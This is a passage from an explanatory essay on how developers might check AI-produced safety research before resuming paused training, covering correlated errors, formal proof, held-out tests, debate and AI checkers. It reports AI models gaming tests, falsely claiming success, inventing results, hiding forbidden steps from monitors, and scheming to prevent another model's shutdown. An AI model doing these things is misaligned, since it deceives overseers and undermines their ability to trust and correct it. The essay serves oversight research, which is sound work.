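After about five papers, more of the same kind make hardly any difference, and even a thousand would leave a 2.4% chance of scheming. Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from cases where the assumption is false, so the developer would do better to test the assumption. Reducing the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.25%. The developer could also use papers that rely on different assumptions. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an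 independent 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would be about 0.27%.

Both remedies require the developer to know what the papers have in common. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internals, but shared biases are harder to spot. Agents that learned from the same reward system may have inherited the same bias, and the people reviewing them may share a different one. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are, and that links can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

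Engineers have proposed mapping such links in safety cases with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. The diagrams make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they only include the links someone has thought to draw. Relying on a few key papers would also be simpler, but if an agent picks them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

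When one halted model has written all ten papers, they share at least the assumption that its scientific judgement is sound.

### Impossible tasks

Current models sometimes present bad work as good. The clearest evidence comes from tasks that nobody can complete honestly, because a tester knows that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

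The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and appears in OpenAI's safety testing report for the model, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Apollo saw no deception on its other tests of whether the model would conceal or misrepresent things. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published results, gives rates for Anthropic's models with and without an instruction not to cheat.

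| Model | Behaviour on impossible coding tasks | Rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheats | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cheats | 45% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheats | 37.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Falsely claims success | 10% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Falsely claims success | 7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claims success | 29% | – |

The two companies' figures measure different things, so they can't be used to judge whose models are more honest. There is also no steady improvement or decline in the figures. GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as the later Astra on tasks chosen to tempt models into it. When a task needed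 a search tool that was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did.

These tests are relevant to a training halt because a model may be told to produce sound evidence that training is safe to resume. If training is not safe to resume, that task is impossible, and models have often cheated when given impossible tasks. A developer can make cheating less likely by asking whether training is safe to resume and accepting "no" or "I can't tell" as a successful answer.

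On ordinary work, Astra was flagged for misbehaviour less often than Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and simulated how Astra would have handled them. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, typically such as overstating confidence or success, in 13.6% of them, compared with 19.5% for Sol. More serious flags were rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

But the monitor judged misbehaviour partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and a model that sincerely draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment might write nothing suspicious. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

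### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

The best evidence on fuzzy research tasks comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

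One question was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

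The problem was mostly poor judgement. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours after small tests, and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same reasoning would be dangerous in a case for resuming training, where a model might search for signs of deception in six ways, find none, and conclude that none exist.

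Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments. When the reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the results contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft.

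The study shows that current agents can be honest, competent engineers and still draw bad conclusions, the combination that worries Bowkis and colleagues. It does not show that errors in AI research go undetected, since the experts found them. The study is also small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Stronger models are already available and may have better judgement, but if they only write better, the same mistakes will be harder to see.

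### More research than people can read

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review needed an expert on the question and took days. A developer relying on a halted model would face the same limit with far more work to review, since the developer can run many copies of the model at once.

If 100 agents each wrote a paper every six days, as the agents in the study did, they would produce about 117 papers a week. If a thorough review takes three working days, ten experts can review about 17 papers a week, so they would need seven weeks to review one week of the agents' work. The agents in the study spent less than half of their $3,000, so a limited budget would do little to slow them.

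Reviewers under that pressure will probably read less carefully. Bowkis and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A larger set of papers also contains more errors in total, and more hidden links that someone could miss when combining the papers.

Conference reviewing suggests what can happen when reviewers have too much to read. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect them to check every line. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and around half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. A company could review its safety research more carefully, but it would have to read less of it or halt for longer.

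A developer could instead ask its model to produce less for people to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check properly, while preserving as much of the information as possible. They propose scoring these results by how well a separate agent can use them to predict the original research's conclusions. A good score would show that the condensed version was faithful to the original, but not that the original was right.

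### The same faults in human research

One could reply that human researchers also overstate their results, share fashionable assumptions and write papers that reviewers misjudge, as the NeurIPS experiments show. A developer that refused to use AI research until it was free of undetected errors should refuse human research too, and then it could never resume training.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to exclude AI research altogether. Bowkis and colleagues support their comparison mainly with argument. They do not count the errors that reviewers missed in AI and human papers on the same questions. AI may even do better on some points. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues readily reported negative results and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers, which human researchers often fail to do.

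The reply is weaker on how errors combine. Ten research groups with different training and rival theories are less likely to share a blind spot than ten copies of one model. The groups also publish slowly enough for others to read and challenge their work. A developer that replaced them with its halted model could lose much of this protection, even if the model made fewer mistakes per paper.

Human science has also relied on finding its mistakes later. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot do this safely, because a mistake may be discovered only after a developer has deployed a misaligned model. That seems too strong for some decisions to resume training. A developer can restart with a small run in a secure environment, examine the resulting model, and stop again if the prediction was wrong. An undetected error in the research may then waste only time and money. The argument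 fully applies to steps the developer could not reverse, such as training a model that might escape its safeguards before anyone had examined it.

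## Findings that can be checked without trusting the model that made them

One possible answer to all of these worries is that an argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it. If a known liar claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication without trusting the liar. A developer could likewise judge a halted model's case for resuming training by the argument alone.

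A listener can check a liar's multiplication by redoing it. But if the liar says he timed a thousand runners and none finished within an hour, nobody who was absent can tell whether he is right. A halted model's case for resuming training will usually contain many reports like this, such as that it ran an experiment, searched the code, or included all the results. The author is irrelevant only to the parts of the case that someone else can check. The developer has to take the model's word for the rest, which brings the circularity back.

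The main ways of checking a finding differ in how much they leave to trust. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What the model supplies | What others check | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A claim and its proof in a formal language | That every step follows from the axioms | The checking program, and that the formal claim means what people need it to mean |
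| Replication | Raw data and a description of the experiment | That fresh code or a fresh experiment gives the same result | That any reused data are genuine and complete, and that the experiment bears on the question |
| Unseen tests | A training method or a trained model | Its score on tests the author never saw | That the tests stayed hidden and measure the right behaviour |
| Debate | An argument, which a second model attacks | The step on which the two models disagree | That the opponent would expose a flaw, and that the judge can settle the dispute |

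### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check. Lean is a widely used example. The author writes a claim, the definitions it uses and a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. In the earlier calculation, *c* was the share of false cases that a checker rejects. For formal claims, a proof checker brings *c* close to 1.

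People still have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. They can reduce this reliance by repeating the check with a checker that someone else wrote. A public benchmark of such checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, went live in 2026, according to Lean's website. A developer that halted a model because of its hacking abilities should also run its checks on a machine the model has never been able to reach.

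Checking that the proof establishes the intended claim is harder. Suppose a model offers a proof that the square of every even number is even, but defines "even" as "divisible by four". The kernel will accept the proof, because the theorem is true under that definition. But the theorem leaves out even numbers such as 6, and someone has to read the definition to notice.

Safety claims leave more room for this sort of mistake. To prove that no program in a sandbox can reach the internet, someone must write a mathematical description of the sandbox and the network around it. The proof applies to that description, so if the description leaves out a connection, the theorem can be true even though a program in the real sandbox can reach the internet. A halted model that wrote the description could omit a connection by accident or on purpose, so engineers should write it themselves or compare it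 closely with the real network.

Nobody knows how to state other claims mathematically. There is no accepted mathematical definition of scheming, and no formula for "the next training run will not make the model dangerous". Formal proof is therefore most useful for claims about safeguards, especially software, and of very little use for claims about a model's character or further training.

### What OpenAI's mathematics papers guarantee

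Astra has already produced findings that others can check without trusting it. On 1 August 2026, six days before its warning about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal version of the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The document is 249 pages long (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026), but a reader who trusts Lean's proof-checking kernel only has to study the formal claims and the definitions and axioms behind them.

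OpenAI published a much larger batch on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 others. The kernel would have rejected any formal proof that depended on the faulty step.

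Experts have to check the unformalised papers, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The research group Epoch AI avoided this problem in its benchmark of unsolved problems by choosing ones whose solutions a program can verify. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the group did so because assessing research papers is laborious and error-prone even for people.

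People also had to confirm that the formal claims in the formalised results matched the original problems. As of 10 October, nobody had done so, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Sometimes the comparison is a small job. One paper, on a function central to the study of prime numbers, is 199 pages long, but its formal claim takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the proof check.

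Readers cannot tell from a valid proof how the model found it. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but no proof checker can confirm that claim.

The number of failed attempts also doesn't affect whether a verified proof is valid. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well, which would help people judge how capable the model is. Failed attempts do matter for most safety evidence, because an experiment that worked once may mean very little if the model ran it 50 times.

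### Replication from raw data

To replicate an experimental finding, someone analyses the raw data, such as complete transcripts and training logs, with new code, because rerunning the author's code would mostly repeat its bugs. This can expose a mistake in the analysis, but it cannot show that the data are genuine or that the author supplied all of them. For that, someone has to repeat the experiment.

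Suppose a halted model reports that a new training method reduces deception. In fact the method does nothing, but the model tried it with 20 random seeds, which are arbitrary starting values that make each training run slightly different. If each run has a 5% chance of looking like a success through luck, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the model runs an experiment 20 times and hands over only the data from one lucky run, reanalyzing that data with fresh code will still confirm the finding. A new run with a new seed would support it only 5% of the time. The developer could also have its own systems record every run, somewhere the model cannot edit the records, so that anyone can see the other 19.

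Even a perfect replication doesn't show that the experiment was a good one, because ten papers that share a false assumption could all replicate.

### Tests that the author has never seen

If a halted model proposes a training method, the developer can train a model with it and score the result on held-out tests, which the halted model could not access while developing the method. Anthropic has studied this arrangement twice, using agents it calls automated alignment researchers.

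The April 2026 study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which devised methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

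(trained model's score − teacher's score) / (best achievable score − teacher's score)

The best achievable score is what the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the best achievable score is 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after learning from the teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Over a combined 800 hours of work, they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they had many chances to fit their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two best methods on other kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while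 the other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many runs, and used the scoring system to work out some of the hidden answers. When the researchers blocked one form of cheating, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

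Some of the shortcuts also passed tests built from different data. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. This trick may work just as well on new mathematics problems, in which case a held-out set would not expose it. But it doesn't help people supervise a system more capable than they are, which was the reason for studying the problem.

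In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, made the tests harder to cheat on. It covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of training it out of a small model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they did not know that another, held-out benchmark existed. They also had to describe each method in a short paper before training began, and could not change the paper after seeing the result.

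Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that each method closed, then averaged these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others.

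The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably reflects some luck as well as the quality of the method.

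A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

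### What a good score leaves unproved

A benchmark can only measure a failure that someone has already thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They checked whether the methods had damaged other abilities, but only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious for anyone deciding whether to lift a halt, because the developer may want to resume that kind of training.

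Most models in the study were small. In one early trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that such methods can work on large models, though the trial covered only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A halted model that did try, and was good at breaking into computer systems, might gain access to the hidden tests.

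Some researchers have a more general objection, known as automation collapse. If an AI agent invents alignment methods and people accept any that pass a fixed set of experiments, someone still has to explain why passing shows that a method is safe, and the explanation has to cover anything the agent might submit. Because people designed the experiments and the acceptance rule, the arrangement amounts to a human-written method for producing safe models. It therefore needs the same kind of safety case as any other such method and has the same limits.

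In the August study, for example, agents did the inventing, but the claim that a trained model is less deceptive depends on deception benchmarks that people chose and validated. If those benchmarks miss an important kind of deception, 150 attempts to improve the score will not reveal it.

Automated research is still worth doing. Agents can search through methods much faster than people can, and the argument is only that their methods deserve the same scrutiny as human ones. But a faster search doesn't reduce the work people must do to justify the tests. A developer that can justify them should also ask whether a simpler arrangement would do. For example, instead of letting an agent design its own traps for a model, the developer could train an attacker to rewrite transcripts until the model misbehaves. It may be easier to work out what such an attacker would miss.

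Alternatively, people can examine the agent's reasoning as well as its scores, so that they accept a method because they understand why it works. This may be practical for now. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than inventing the ideas would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and verify if developers reward agents only for results.

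### Debate before a human judge

Debate is meant to help people assess reasoning that is too long or difficult for them to check alone. One model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person decides which model made the better case. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose a halted model gives an argument with 1,024 steps for resuming training, and the judge only has time to check one. The defender states what the first half of the argument establishes, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, a single step remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024) for the judge to check. The defender commits to a conclusion in every round, so it cannot revise its earlier claims when the opponent gets close to the error.

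The judge must be able to decide the final step correctly. That is realistic if the step is a calculation or a line in a log, but much less so if the models disagree about whether small training runs predict the behaviour of a large one. Some arguments also don't divide neatly into steps. An opponent might have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step is at fault, and a judge who insisted on a specific error would then side with the defender.

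The judge also relies on the opponent to find and report errors. An opponent that is another copy of the halted model might share its blind spots or its incentive to get training resumed. If the opponent raises no objection, the finding may still be flawed.

### Reporting a flaw and reporting none

When a model reports a flaw, such as a bad line of code or a prompt that makes another model misbehave, an engineer can examine it and confirm it without knowing why the model reported it. But the value of a report that there are no flaws depends on where the model looked, how hard it tried and whether it disclosed everything it found.

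People may still need to know how the model found a flaw to judge how much it matters. A model could try thousands of rewordings of a harmless prompt until one triggered bad behaviour, and then present that prompt as something an ordinary user might type. The behaviour would be real but might almost never occur in practice.

Only some of the August study's findings can be checked without trusting the model that made them. Anyone with the transcripts can check whether the agents cheated in the 39 attempts that the monitor flagged. The monitor found nothing in the other 1,562, but it may have missed some cheating. If it caught 80% of the cases, it missed about ten, and if it caught half, it missed 39. Anthropic says it is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of them, because the agents still tend to reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning.

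Even an honest and thorough search may not rule out rare failures. If a model passes all 1,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.3%. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks would pass all 1,000 tests 99% of the time. If it did a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

A case for lifting a halt consists largely of claims that something is absent, such as a way out of the sandbox or a hidden objective. The flaws that a halted model reports mostly support keeping the halt. Fixing them makes the system safer but doesn't show that no others remain.

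Formal proof is the main way to make a claim of absence checkable. Anyone can check a proof that no route leads out of a sandbox, though the proof covers only the sandbox as the engineers have described it. Where nobody can write such a proof, the developer can test the model's search instead. For example, the developer might hide 20 flaws in its own code and ask the model to find them. If the model finds all 20, the developer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of flaws like those. But this test mainly measures skill and effort, because a dishonest model that recognised the planted flaws could report them all and leave out a real one.

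The developer can also ask the model to list every component it tested, then check a random sample of the list against the developer's own logs. If the model had skipped a tenth of the listed components, a sample of 30 would include at least one skipped component about 96% of the time, and the logs would show that no test had run on it. The logs would be less useful against a model that tested every component with attacks it knew would fail.

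## Using other AI models as checkers

A halted model can produce research far faster than people can review it, so a developer will be tempted to give much of the checking to another AI model. The developer could use another copy of the halted model, an older and weaker model of its own, a rival developer's model, or a model trained separately for checking. These models differ in how much of their weights, training data and training methods they share with the halted model, how well they can follow its work, and whether they might have an interest in the result.

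| Checker | Shared lineage | Ability to follow the work | Possible interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Everything | Equal to the author's | The same as the author's |
| Older model, same developer | Much of the data and methods, perhaps some weights | Lower, perhaps too low | It may favour a relative |
| Rival's model | Mostly public text, and perhaps text written by other models | Similar, if the rival is not far behind | It may protect other models, and its owner may gain from a longer halt |
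| Model trained for checking | Depends on the starting model and the training data | Best on flaws like those in its training | Depends on what its training rewarded |

A copy of the halted model is the easiest checker to obtain and the least independent. It can still catch slips that vary by chance from one run to the next, such as a mistyped variable. It is much less likely to catch mistakes that both are prone to because of their shared training.

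### How often two checkers miss the same flaw

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the second checker is no more likely to miss a flaw because the first one did, and both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, if each checker misses a share *p* of flaws and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

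The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checkers miss exactly the same flaws. If each checker misses 10% of flaws and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

The developer in the earlier example began with a 20% chance that its model was misaligned. The last column of the table below shows that chance after both checkers have passed the model's safety case.

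| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Remaining chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 2.4% |

With one of these checkers, the chance would be 2.4%. Adding a second would cut that by a factor of almost ten if the two checkers' misses were independent, but by less than half if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

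Adding a third checker may not help much. Suppose the correlation arises because no model of this kind can detect about 5.3% of flaws, and each model independently misses 5% of the rest. Two checkers together then miss about 5.5% of all flaws, and three still miss about 5.3%. More checkers of this kind would leave the undetectable flaws in place, as happens with the false assumption shared by ten favourable papers.

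A developer can estimate the joint-miss rate by planting flaws and counting how many get past both checkers. If each checker misses 10% of 200 planted flaws, about two should get past both if the checkers are independent, and about 11 if their misses correlate at 0.5. But this only works for failures common enough to count. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

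### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have relied on this assumption before. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

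Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times.

In an extreme case, one Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program also failed all of those tests. The California program failed only 936 tests in all, so we would expect less than one shared failure by chance. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59, even though the programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

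Some mistakes were common because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code reports that the agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, and 48 of them passed the acceptance test. If the Pascal programs had failed independently, six shared failures would be expected in a million tests, but there were 426. For Rust, 6 were expected and there were 424, and for Python, 57 were expected and there were 424. Changing the vendor and the programming language therefore did not make the agents' mistakes independent.

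These programs all attempted the same task, whereas a checker reviews another model's work. Finding a mistake may be easier than avoiding one, but the checker may also accept the author's reasoning and make the same mistake. The faults in both experiments were also accidental. A halted model that deliberately left a flaw in its work could choose one that its checkers were likely to miss, which would strengthen the correlation.

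Knight and Leveson thought that adding more versions might still give a system the reliability it needed, provided that its designers allowed for shared failures when they predicted that reliability.

### Rival developers' models make similar mistakes

A rival's model may make mistakes similar to those of a developer's own model, even though it is the obvious choice for a capable checker without shared lineage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

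Matching mistakes are a particular problem for checking. Disagreement between checkers prompts staff to look more closely, so if two checkers make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to investigate.

After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, models from the same company matched more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. On the first set, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. A pair matched about five points more often if one of the two models was a standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer that replaces its own model with a rival's best one may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

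Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Goel and colleagues built their measure on an older one called error consistency, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often by chance:

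(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, like the correlated checkers in the earlier example, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Those two checkers would let through 5.5 times as many flaws as independent ones, yet a developer might find 91% agreement reassuring. Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

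Both studies used models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging a safety case, so the studies' figures cannot simply replace *r* in the joint-miss formula. However, the coding agents' shared failures suggest that newer models still have the problem, at least in programming.

### Judges that prefer familiar work

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same questions were multiple-choice, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

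Models also favour their own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own text and preferred it, and that models better at recognising it were more biased towards it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, could strengthen both tendencies. This is a reason not to use a copy of the halted model to judge its work.

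Some of the apparent favouritism may be good judgement. A strong model ought to prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for confusing this preference with bias. But using a different model as the judge may not remove the real bias. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), citing work by Wataoka and colleagues, attributes that bias to familiarity, so a judge may favour text that resembles what it learned from, whoever wrote it. A rival's model could then be persuaded by a halted model's bad argument because both learned to argue in similar ways.

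### Traits that pass through training data

A developer could instead train a model specifically to find flaws. However, the halted model could influence the checker through the checker's training data, even if people have examined those data and found nothing wrong.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. When they trained a "student" from the same base model on the numbers, the student often acquired the preference for owls (Feng, Springer and colleagues, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026). Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

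Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing.

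Feng and colleagues dispute the first of these results. When they chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each size of add-on, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Fully trainable students could still acquire the preference from far more data, so training all of a checker's weights does not guarantee that it will avoid the effect.

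A different starting model gives better but incomplete protection. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials, mostly with very small models. They counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

| What student and teacher shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the preference among those runs |
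|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last is for Pythia paired with another family, OLMo. Results about whether a tiny model picks up a fondness for bears are weak evidence about whether a large one would inherit a habit of overlooking deception. But they suggest that the riskiest way to build a checker is to start from the halted model's own base and have the halted model label the training examples. That method would be convenient, but it is close to the arrangement where traits pass most easily. It would be safer to start from another developer's openly available model and use labels written by people.

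The same concern applies to older models. If the developer used an older model to write training data for the halted one, the two models may share traits that came from the older one.

### Checkers that protect other models

Even a checker that doesn't share the halted model's lineage might try to protect it. In early 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models either to assess another model's work or to manage the files holding its weights. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that doing the task faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown.

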